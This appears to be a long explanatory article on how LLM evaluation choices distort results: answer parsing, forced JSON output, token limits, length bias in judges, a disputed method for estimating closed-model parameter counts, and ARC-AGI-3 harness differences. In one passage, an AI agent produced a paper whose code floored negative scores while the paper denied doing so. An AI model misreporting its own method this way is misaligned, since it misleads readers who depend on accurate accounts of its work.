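Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small model, with 210 million parameters, only to decide whether a reply matches the answer key. It agreed with the reference decisions on 98.5% of MMLU answers. But the same judge made those decisions and labelled the training data, so the small model may have learned the judge's mistakes.

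A fourth approach is to remove the options, let the model answer freely and match its answer to the key. The model then can't guess a letter or rule out the other options. This works only for questions that make sense without options, which excludes "Which of these is not a mammal?" It also needs a judge, or a program that tolerates differences in format, to match the answers. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that a rule-based program had rejected "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" because the key was "3,5,7", and "864" because the key included the unit, square inches.

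Evaluators must also decide how to score replies that they cannot parse. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that its parser succeeded on 98.7% of 500 replies checked by hand. In the rest, the model had contradicted itself, buried the answer in thousands of tokens or repeated characters endlessly. The paper calls these genuine model failures but excludes them from its accuracy scores. If they are model failures, they should count as wrong, because excluding them favours models that ramble on hard questions. At 1.3% of replies, the choice makes little difference on average, but it could matter for a model that often fails this way.

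### Do formats such as JSON make models less accurate?

Evaluators can avoid misread answers by requiring a format that software can read reliably. The most common is JSON, which puts each value in a named field. An evaluator can request JSON in the prompt or enforce it through constrained decoding, which blocks any next token that would break the format.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reason worse when they have to answer in structured formats such as JSON. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in plain text and 49.3% when the prompt specified the fields of a JSON reply. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 86.5% to 23.4%.

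Some of these losses had little to do with reasoning ability. The parser failed on about 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies to GSM8K, which probably explains most of its drop. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of several words with the provider's JSON mode on, it put the answer field before the reasoning field in every reply, so the reasoning came too late to help. Parsing errors don't explain every loss. Tam and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B lost 38 points on the same letter task, although the parser failed on fewer than 0.2% of its replies. On some classification tasks JSON raised the score, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

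The company dottxt, which develops software for constrained decoding, replied in 2024 that the comparison was unfair because the prompts differed. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, support this objection with a proof. They hold the prompt, the required format and the model's reasoning fixed, and assume that the format permits the right answer. Then

P(right answer with constraint) = P(right answer without constraint) / Z

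At each token of the right answer, the model gives some total probability to all the permitted tokens. Z is the product of these totals. It can't exceed 1, so the constraint can't lower the chance of a right answer.

Suppose a model gives a right answer in the required format 60% of the time, gives a wrong answer in that format 20% of the time, and starts with forbidden text the other 20%. Z is then 0.8, and the constraint raises the score from 60% to 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%. But the proof counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong. If all the forbidden replies contained the right answer in ordinary prose, a human reader would have scored the unconstrained model at 80%. Part of the benefit from constrained decoding may therefore be better answer extraction.

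Six Qwen models scored 2.8 to 5.8 points higher on the letter task with constraints than without, given the same reasoning in both conditions. The constraints ruled out some impossible answers as well as faulty formats, so the gain doesn't come from the format alone.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from that of forcing it. Across six open models, three reasoning benchmarks and four formats, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and forcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Formatted replies were usually shorter than plain ones, and answers tended to change from right to wrong where the length changed most. The format seems to have reduced the amount of written working. Most of the loss disappeared when the models could reason first, or answer in plain text and convert the answer in a second step.

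Even this careful comparison first overstated the loss. The average loss on MATH-500 was 10.1 points when a rule-based program graded the answers, but 6.6 when a judge model did. The results differed because the program had more trouble reading correct answers in the required formats than in plain text.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* reached a different conclusion about where the loss arises. It tested three open models on 200 GSM8K problems with reasoning off:

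| | Plain text | JSON requested | JSON forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Here the request did little harm, but forcing the format lowered Llama's score by 25 points. This is compatible with the proof, which assumes the reasoning stays fixed. A constraint applied while the model is still reasoning can change that reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that the result may then be better or worse. The loss varies so much between models that an evaluator can't correct for it without testing each one.

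Small models appear to be especially at risk from format requirements. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that following a format can take up a material part of the capacity of a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and warns of wrong answers in valid JSON. Checking that the output parses won't catch these errors. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) had models write an unconstrained draft before the constrained answer. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the share of GSM8K answers that were both correct and valid rose from 15.2% to 39.0%.

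Format requests affect newer closed models less. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing on average when Lee and colleagues asked for a format, and they often improved on logic puzzles. However, forcing XML, another structured format, lowered GPT-5.4 nano's maths score by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Forcing JSON did not cause a similar drop, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON.

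### Answers that stop too early

A tight output limit can cut a reply off before the answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* varied only this limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K:

| Token limit | Replies cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

In a similar run, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only seven of the 1,319 answers, and the average reply grew from 290 to 293 tokens. A generous limit adds few tokens on this test because the model normally stops by itself. But a limit that is high enough for one prompt can be too low for another. The same model did much better at 256 tokens in *The Coupling Tax*, presumably because its replies were shorter.

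NVIDIA's software counts how many replies started reasoning and how many finished it, so evaluators can see how often reasoning used up the limit.

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (*Broken Chains*, 2026) tested whether part of a chain of thought is better than none. They measured how many tokens four models used without a limit, then allowed them between 10% and 70% of that number. With half its usual tokens on AIME problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53% when told to answer without reasoning and 17% with a chain of thought. With 30% of its usual tokens, it scored 47% without reasoning and 7% with a chain of thought.

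Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads the model. A simpler explanation is that many replies ended before the model gave any answer, but the paper doesn't report how many did. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by closing the unfinished reasoning and leaving room for an answer, as some of the budget methods described earlier do.

The two conditions also had different limits, because Su and colleagues set each limit as a share of what that condition normally used. The 53% may include some written working, since models often ignore an instruction to answer directly. The AIME percentages all fit a set of 30 problems, which would mean 16 right answers against 5. That difference is too large to dismiss as chance, but so few problems would give only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

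The loss also varies between models. With chains of thought at a tenth of their usual length, Grok 4.1 still scored 83%, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored zero. Applying the same low limit to every model can therefore change their ranking.

### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Output limits were also central to a well-known dispute in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to reason less, although they had tokens left. The researchers took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on how well such models reason.

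Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists the model Claude Opus as a co-author, and blamed the test. The models had to write out every move, and a stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a full answer to a large puzzle would not fit within the output limit. Some models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would generate the moves, models did well on a puzzle with 15 discs. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the Apple study were also impossible to solve, and the grading program had marked models wrong for not solving them.

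Output limits can explain only some of the Tower of Hanoi failures. If each move takes about ten tokens, ten discs need 1,023 moves and about 10,000 tokens, while 13 discs need 8,191 moves and about 82,000 tokens. Some of the models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, so the list of moves alone stops fitting at about 13 discs. Accuracy collapsed earlier, at around eight to ten discs. The models also needed tokens for reasoning, but they did not use all the tokens available. Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and it contained mistakes.

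*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both tests. Reasoning models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when the test included only solvable puzzles. The objection about impossible puzzles therefore holds up better than the one about output limits. All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show what current models can do.

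### When the longer answer wins

Cut-off and misread answers mostly lower scores, but a judge who has no answer key and picks the better of two replies can reward a model for things other than being right. Both human and model judges tend to prefer longer replies, and often those with headings and lists. The caveats and explanations that cause a pattern-matching program to misread an answer may therefore raise the model's score with these judges.

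AlpacaEval reports how often a judge model prefers a model's replies to those of a baseline. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the same GPT-4 model scored about 23% when asked for shorter replies and about 64% when asked for longer ones. They then used a regression to estimate what the score would be if both replies were equally long, which narrowed the range to about 42–52%. This also raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous replies, from 0.94 to 0.98.

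Human voters have similar preferences, so Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, corrected Chatbot Arena's own ranking. In simplified form, their model is

P(voter prefers A to B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B + w × d)

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference in style between their replies and w is the weight that voters give to it. The full version has separate terms for length, headings, bold text and lists, and length had by far the largest weight. Ranking the models by s alone lowered GPT-4o mini and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

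A longer reply may win because it looks thorough or because it contains more useful information. The regression attributes both effects to length, an assumption that can't be tested with the votes. If a model's replies are long because they are more complete, its corrected score may be too low.

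## What happened when factual recall was used to estimate model size?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how many weights, or parameters, their leading models have. In April 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, estimated the numbers from how many obscure facts each model could recall. His paper, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread quickly on Twitter. In May two other researchers corrected the scoring, removed some faulty questions and got about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised paper gives 4.7 trillion. Reasoning, refusals and the scoring rule all had large effects on these estimates, because a small change in the score produces a large change in the estimated size.

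### From obscure facts to a parameter count

A model can't work out the year a small town was founded, so it must have stored the fact, and its weights can store a limited amount. In controlled experiments, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found a limit of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, while other estimates range from 1.4 to 3.6. Li tested open models whose sizes are public, fitted a line to their scores, and used the line to convert the scores of closed models into sizes. He did not calculate sizes from a storage limit, which would have meant counting everything a model knows.

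The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Li used six "landmark" models of increasing strength to assign questions to most of the tiers. A question belongs to one of these tiers if that tier's landmark answers it correctly and the next weaker landmark does not.

| Tier | Landmark | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | The capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
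| 3 | Qwen3 32B | The year of the Battle of Hastings |
| 4 | Qwen3 235B | The year Lawrence Heritage State Park was founded |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | The year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | The year the Museu da Misericórdia was founded |
| 7 | None answers correctly | The country in which Tadekho Hill lies |

Every question in the top three tiers either comes from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or is about a computer scientist. For the computer scientist questions, the model is asked to give the researcher's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author, or to say that it doesn't know the person. A judge model grades each answer, and the overall score is the average of the seven tier scores.

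In the revised paper, the line for 93 open models is

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(size in billions) + 0.242

so a model with ten times as many parameters scores 15.9 points higher. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li turns the formula round:

size in billions = 10^((accuracy − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of 10^3.67 billion parameters, or about 4,700 billion. Under the same formula, a gap of d points between two scores corresponds to a size ratio of 10^(d / 15.9), so one extra point raises the estimate by about 16%.

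The line fits the open models well, with an R² of 0.910. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.48, and 28% were wrong by more than a factor of two. The 90% interval spans a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, equivalent to roughly eight points of accuracy. The interval may be too narrow for the largest models, because the only open ones with a trillion parameters or more are DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi's K2 series, and estimates of several trillion extend the line past its last data points.

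### How reasoning changed the estimates

Li tested 30 models with reasoning both on and off. Reasoning raised the score for 18 of them, and the average change across all 30 was a gain of 2.3 points. That gain multiplies the estimated size by about 1.4, which is well within the method's margin of error. But individual changes ranged from −11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reduces its estimated size to a fifth, to +17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which multiplies it by 12. The median gain, calculated from the published scores, is less than one point, and for 19 of the 30 models the scores in the two modes were within three points of each other.

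DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most informative case because its size, 1.6 trillion parameters, is public. The formula gives 181 billion with reasoning off, about a ninth of the true figure, and 2.2 trillion with reasoning on.

Li interprets the average gain as better retrieval of stored facts, in line with the evidence that reasoning helps models recall what they have already learned. He blames the losses largely on models that refuse more when they reason. His own tables suggest that refusals played a part in the large gains too. These are the results on tier 5 for the three models whose scores changed most:

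| | Overall score | Tier 5 right | Tier 5 wrong | Tier 5 declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 60.1% | 34% | 2% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning on | 77.3% | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning off | 56.1% | 25% | 1% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning on | 70.7% | 71% | 6% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 72.6% | 77% | 8% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 61.6% | 48% | 2% | 50% |

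The last column is approximate because it was calculated by subtracting right and wrong answers from the total, and some answers earned half a point. Still, all three models scored higher when they declined less and lower when they declined more. Reasoning may have led the first two models to answer more often partly by helping them find the right answer, since most of the extra answers were right. But with reasoning off, DeepSeek V4 Pro was right on more than 90% of the tier-5 questions it attempted, so its score was low because it attempted too few of them.

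The main table of closed models lists each one in whichever mode scored higher. Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher with reasoning on, which gives an estimate of 847 billion parameters. With reasoning off, the formula would give about 100 billion. Choosing the higher score makes sense for a measure of stored facts, since both modes use the same weights, but it means the table mixes the two modes. The line fitted to open models mixes them too, since ten of the 52 open models that use all their weights for every token ran with reasoning on.

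### What refusals hid

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.6% and declines 15% of the tier-5 questions. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scores 51.1% and declines 85%. The 21.5-point gap corresponds to a factor of about 22 in size. Taken literally, the scores imply that the older model has about 1.1 trillion parameters and the newer one 49 billion.

The Claude Opus series appears to shrink in the same way. With reasoning off, the estimate falls from 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 to 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Over the same three releases, the share of tier-5 questions that the models decline rises from about 16% to 36% and then 55%. Li attributes the falling estimates to refusals rather than to smaller models.

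He calls this a cost of safety tuning, but most of these refusals are probably abstentions. The judge grouped "I don't know", expressions of uncertainty and outright refusals together. Half of the tier-5 questions are about researchers and invite the model to say if it doesn't know the person, and facts such as a town's founding year are hardly dangerous. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to be more careful about facts they are unsure of.

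Li describes the estimates for models that refuse questions as lower bounds, because the revised scoring counts refusals as wrong. It is unclear how much higher these models would have scored if they had answered. GPT-5-mini got few more questions right when Kalai and colleagues told it always to answer, and Sonnet 4 may likewise have declined mostly because it couldn't answer correctly. Li accepts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers make it plausible, but don't prove, that Sonnet 4 can recall the same facts.

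Sonnet 4's results with reasoning on provide more direct evidence. It answered 34% of tier-5 questions correctly, up from 15% with reasoning off, while wrong answers rose only from 1% to 2%. The weights were the same, and a founding year is hard to work out by reasoning, so the model must have stored at least some of the facts it had declined to give. But its overall score rose only to 57.4%, still 15 points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and it is unclear whether it has stored the rest.

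The lower bound also applies only to the score, not to the model's size. Refusals lower a size estimate, but other factors can raise it. With reasoning off, the formula gives 1.5 trillion parameters for the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash, more than five times its actual 284 billion. A closed model could therefore be smaller than its supposed lower bound.

### The hidden floor

In the original version, a right answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reran Li's code and found that it replaced a model's negative score on any tier with zero, although Li's paper expressly denied this.

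Suppose a small model attempts all 200 questions in tier 6 and gets 10 right. Its score should be (10 − 190) / 200, or −0.90, but the floor raises it to zero, the same score it would get by declining every question. Small models guess a lot and are usually wrong on the hard tiers, so the floor helped them most. Removing it lowered the average score of models with fewer than a billion parameters from about 0.05 to −0.39. The average for models with more than 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51.

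Raising the small models' scores makes the line flatter, so each extra point implies a larger increase in size. In the original fit, ten times as many parameters added 14.7 points. Without the floor, they added about 28. A model that scores ten points above another would be 4.8 times as large according to the fit with the floor, and 2.3 times as large according to the fit without it. The error therefore grows the further a model lies beyond the open models, and the estimates that attracted attention were for models in that range.

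Sturgeon and Chan also looked for faulty questions and flagged 131 of the 1,400. These included 86 of the 345 researcher questions, flagged because at least two researchers with 50 or more citations shared the name. One Wikidata question, on which country Cape Simpson is in, accepts only Greenland, although Alaska and the Antarctic each have a Cape Simpson too. The answer key also lists the researcher Dan Suciu under programming languages, but his most-cited work is on databases, so a model that answered "databases" lost a point for what was arguably the better answer.

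With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 0.3 to 8.3 trillion. Most of the drop came from the floor correction. Sturgeon and Chan take the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices to estimate the size of closed models, and they don't claim that 1.5 trillion is right.

Removing the floor also made the line fit worse. R² fell from 0.917 to 0.815, and the 90% interval widened from a factor of 3.0 to a factor of 5.7 in each direction. One reader of the critique objected that any scoring formula is arbitrary and that the one without a floor predicts the known sizes less well. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the floor, but Li's paper didn't include it, because the scoring described there had no floor.

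The critique found two more ways the test could measure something other than knowledge. If a request to a model failed, the code returned an empty answer, which the judge classed as a refusal. Chan discovered this when he ran out of credit with the company running the models, and GPT-4o mini appeared to refuse everything from tier 4 onwards. The researcher questions also give half marks for the right field alone and full marks if the model adds a correct detail. Anthropic's models earned full marks about 16 percentage points more often than is typical of other companies' models. Sturgeon and Chan suspect this is partly because Claude tends to cite evidence at length.

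### Reasoning under three scoring rules

In the original results, turning reasoning on raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 2.4 to 5.3 trillion parameters, a factor of 2.2. After the corrections, the factor was 1.2. For Grok 4.20, the factor fell only from 4.9 to 3.9. Sturgeon and Chan conclude that reasoning has little effect on the estimated size of most frontier models, though they didn't have time to find out why the gaps narrowed.

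The steeper line explains part of the change. About five points of accuracy correspond to a factor of 2.2 in model size on the original line, but only 1.5 on the steeper one. The rest of the change for Opus 4.6 must come from the scores themselves.

For some smaller models, the scoring rule even determines whether reasoning appears to help. The table gives the change in score when reasoning is turned on. The first two columns come from the critique and the third from the scores in Li's revised paper, which no longer penalizes wrong answers and leaves out some ambiguous questions:

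| | Penalty, with floor | Penalty, no floor | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +1.4 | −14 | +4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.1 | −8 | +8.1 |
| Hunyuan A13B | −0.1 | −11 | +3.7 |

These models decline to answer less often when they reason. On tier 7, reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's right answers from 8% to 15% of the questions, and its wrong answers from 19% to 58%. Without a penalty for wrong answers, its score rises by seven points. With a one-point penalty and no floor, its score falls by 32 points, and adding the floor removes most of that loss. An evaluator who saw the scores under only one of these rules could confidently draw a conclusion about how reasoning affects recall that the other scores don't support.

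### Li's reply and the revision

Li (2026) answered in the comments that the criticisms were fair. An AI agent had produced the paper, the code and the questions in about four days, as a test of what the agent could do, and nobody had reviewed the work before he posted it. He had chosen the scoring rule that best fitted the open models. He then published the estimates that other rules would have given, in trillions of parameters:

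| Scoring of wrong answers | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.6 | 1.7 | 0.908 |
| Half a point, with floor | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.920 |
| Half a point, no floor | 3.1 | 1.8 | 0.878 |
| One point, with floor (as published) | 8.8 | 3.6 | 0.917 |
| One point, no floor | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.784 |

The published row gives 8.8 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 instead of 9.7 trillion because it uses the score with reasoning off. When Li fitted the line only to mixture-of-experts models, which use just some of their weights for each token, the estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 2.6 to 10.4 trillion. The estimated ratio between the two models also varies, with GPT-5.5 more than four times as large as Opus 4.7 in the first row and the same size in the last.

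Three of the rules fit the open models almost equally well, but their estimates for Opus 4.7 differ by a factor of two, so R² is not enough to choose between them. Li wrote that "no single point estimate is honest" and that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

His revised paper drops the penalty, so no score can be negative and the floor no longer matters. It also removes 89 ambiguous questions, leaving 1,311, and reports the results as "effective knowledge capacity", the size of open model expected to score the same. For GPT-5.5 this is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The critics' figure is at the very bottom of that range.

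In his reply, Li had estimated GPT-5.5 at 7.6 trillion parameters under the same no-penalty rule. The set of open models and some of the questions changed between the two estimates, and one or both of these changes presumably account for most of the drop to 4.7 trillion. Removing the ambiguous questions doesn't explain it, since the revised paper reports that this moved the estimates for frontier models by less than 5%.

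Li's reason for removing the penalty is simplicity. Several penalties fit the open models slightly better, but each of them gives the researcher a number to adjust, and he wants a measure that nobody can tune toward a preferred answer. That is a good reason, but the simplest rule still favours some models over others. The revised paper shows how the estimates depend on the penalty when the floor stays in place, again in trillions:

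| Points lost per wrong answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 5.3 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

GPT-4.1 almost always guesses, while Opus 4.7 often declines to answer. GPT-4.1 therefore looks four times as large as Opus 4.7 when wrong answers aren't penalized, but Opus 4.7 looks slightly larger under the heaviest penalty.

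Guessing can raise a model's score even on the hardest questions. SmolLM2-360M, an open model with 0.36 billion parameters, scored 18% on tier 7, while GPT-5.5 scored 20%. The small model can't have learned nearly as many obscure facts as GPT-5.5, but it answered every question and occasionally got some credit for guessing a country or a researcher's field. Each tier is a seventh of the total, so those 18 points add about 2.6 to the overall score, enough to raise a size estimate by almost half. Li acknowledges that tier 7 scores partly reflect luck.

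### Which claims survived

Three of Li's findings passed every test that Sturgeon and Chan tried. All three concern open models, whose sizes are known.

Factual recall rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. The slope stayed at about 15 points per tenfold increase whether the fit included only small models, only large ones or only one type of design. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which tested models with questions about scholarly references, supports the general relationship. It found that recall depends on both the number of parameters and how often a topic appears in the training data, which together explained about 60% of the variation among 16 models. But its curve is S-shaped and levels off at both ends. If recall on Li's questions also levels off, a straight line would give poor estimates for models larger than any in the fit.

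Models of a given size have not become better at recalling obscure facts over time. An earlier paper proposed a "densing law", by which capability per parameter doubles every few months. That would have added more than a point a month to Li's scores at a fixed size. The revised paper finds an increase of 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Li presents this as a refutation of the law, but Sturgeon and Chan point out that the law was never meant to cover factual recall. On GPQA Diamond, where reasoning matters more, models of the same size did improve, by about two points a month, so a GPQA score is a much poorer guide to size than a factual recall score.

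In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicts recall better than the number used for each token. Sturgeon and Chan think the original comparison exaggerated the difference, because the number used per token varies little between these models. But other checks supported the finding, and a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters recalls facts about as well as an ordinary model of that size.

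The estimates for individual closed models did not hold up. The revised paper still aims to recover their rough scale and relative ranking, but its interval for GPT-5.5 spans a factor of ten, and the order of GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 depends on the penalty. The ranking is more trustworthy between models that decline about equally often. AIMS's *IKP*, an entry in a Stanford lab's database of benchmarks, gives results for 170 models, counts refusals as wrong and describes the test as a way to estimate a closed model's parameter count. Using those results to estimate size also requires each model's refusal rate.

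## Should models be compared under the same settings or each at its best?

Whether models should be compared under the same settings depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A setting that helps define what is being measured should be the same for every model. For example, a test of what the weights store has to rule out web search for all of them. Other settings only affect whether a model can show what it can do, and using the same ones for every model can put some of them at a disadvantage. In November 2026, differences in what the test software let a model remember made the difference between scores of 70% and 100%.

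### One model, two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals players must discover by trial and error. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human testers. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model to reach 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

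The setups differ in the harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and tools. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each developer built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes long histories, a step called compaction.

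| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points. Comparing Astra's 100% with the adapter to Fable's 81.2% on the standard harness reverses the ranking, but those scores come from different tests. The choice of harness also changes the gap between models. Astra leads Gemini by 20.5 points on the standard harness but by only 2.5 with the adapter, where both score so close to the maximum that the games can hardly separate them.

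The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for publicizing a score of 99.9% when the model had scored 62.7% on the standard harness. ARC Prize had published both figures on launch day. Its page, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the score and the cost of the run at every level of reasoning effort. The costs here are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

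| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Reasoning effort affects scores a great deal on the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Oddly, the model did twice as well at "none" as at "low" on the standard harness. UK AISI lists "none" as a setting that GPT-6 Astra rejects, so it isn't clear what the label means here. If the model put its working in its visible notes instead of in hidden reasoning, the standard harness would have kept it, which might explain the higher score. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so a difference as small as 98.4%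 versus 99.9% may be chance.

### Are identical settings equal treatment?

OpenAI had already argued against the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official test, which puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI watched it play and found two causes. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

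OpenAI then ran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, both of which it uses in ChatGPT. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI's main argument is that it trains its models to keep their reasoning throughout a task, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them under unfamiliar conditions. The same objection applies to making a reasoning model answer immediately. The same rule can lower the scores of one developer's models much more than another's.

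According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features available in Claude's. If it had, the test conditions weren't fully identical.

ARC Prize's own testing policy weakens its case. The policy aims to give people and models exactly the same procedure, but the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. In the harness's favour, a model can write down anything it may need later, and anyone can read those notes, while ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to manage with notes alone.

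OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but Gemini 4 Argon gained more from the adapter than GPT-6.2 Astra did, so provider-specific memory doesn't help only OpenAI's models. ARC Prize now reports both scores with separate labels. Reporting both seems right, because customers will use the model with its memory features on, while researchers may want to know how well it decides what to write down.

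Identical settings can also make comparisons between two versions of one model misleading. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. With reasoning on and a limit of 32,768 tokens for both versions, the score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The original model had repeated itself until it hit the limit on 93% of the problems. With reasoning off, which is the default, it scored 44–52% under the same limit. The edit had mostly repaired a fault that the default setting avoids.

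Sometimes evaluators can't make the settings identical. Epoch AI lists "GPT-5 (high)" with a score of 150.0 and "Claude Opus 4.5 (32k thinking)" with 149.6. OpenAI decides what "high" means, while the Claude setting is a number of tokens, and there is no way to convert one into the other.

### Matching the settings to the purpose

An evaluator can use the same settings for every model, the best known settings for each, the provider's defaults, or a range of settings plotted as a curve. Most purposes call for a mixture:

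| Purpose | Keep the same | Allow to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Compare stored knowledge | Questions, scoring rule, no tools | Prompt and reasoning mode |
| Find the upper limit for a risk assessment | Tasks and standard of success | Prompts, tools, effort, safeguards |
| Describe what users get | Tasks and grading | Each product's defaults |
| Compare value for money | Tasks and the way of counting cost | Effort, across its whole range |

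The best argument for identical settings is that nobody can adjust them to favour a model. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) ran 30 models under standardized conditions. Before it, evaluators had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and some prominent models had no test in common. HELM raised the average to 96%. A shared setup also makes adding a new model much less work, because nobody has to search for the settings that suit it. But HELM predates reasoning modes, and models at that time differed in fewer settings.

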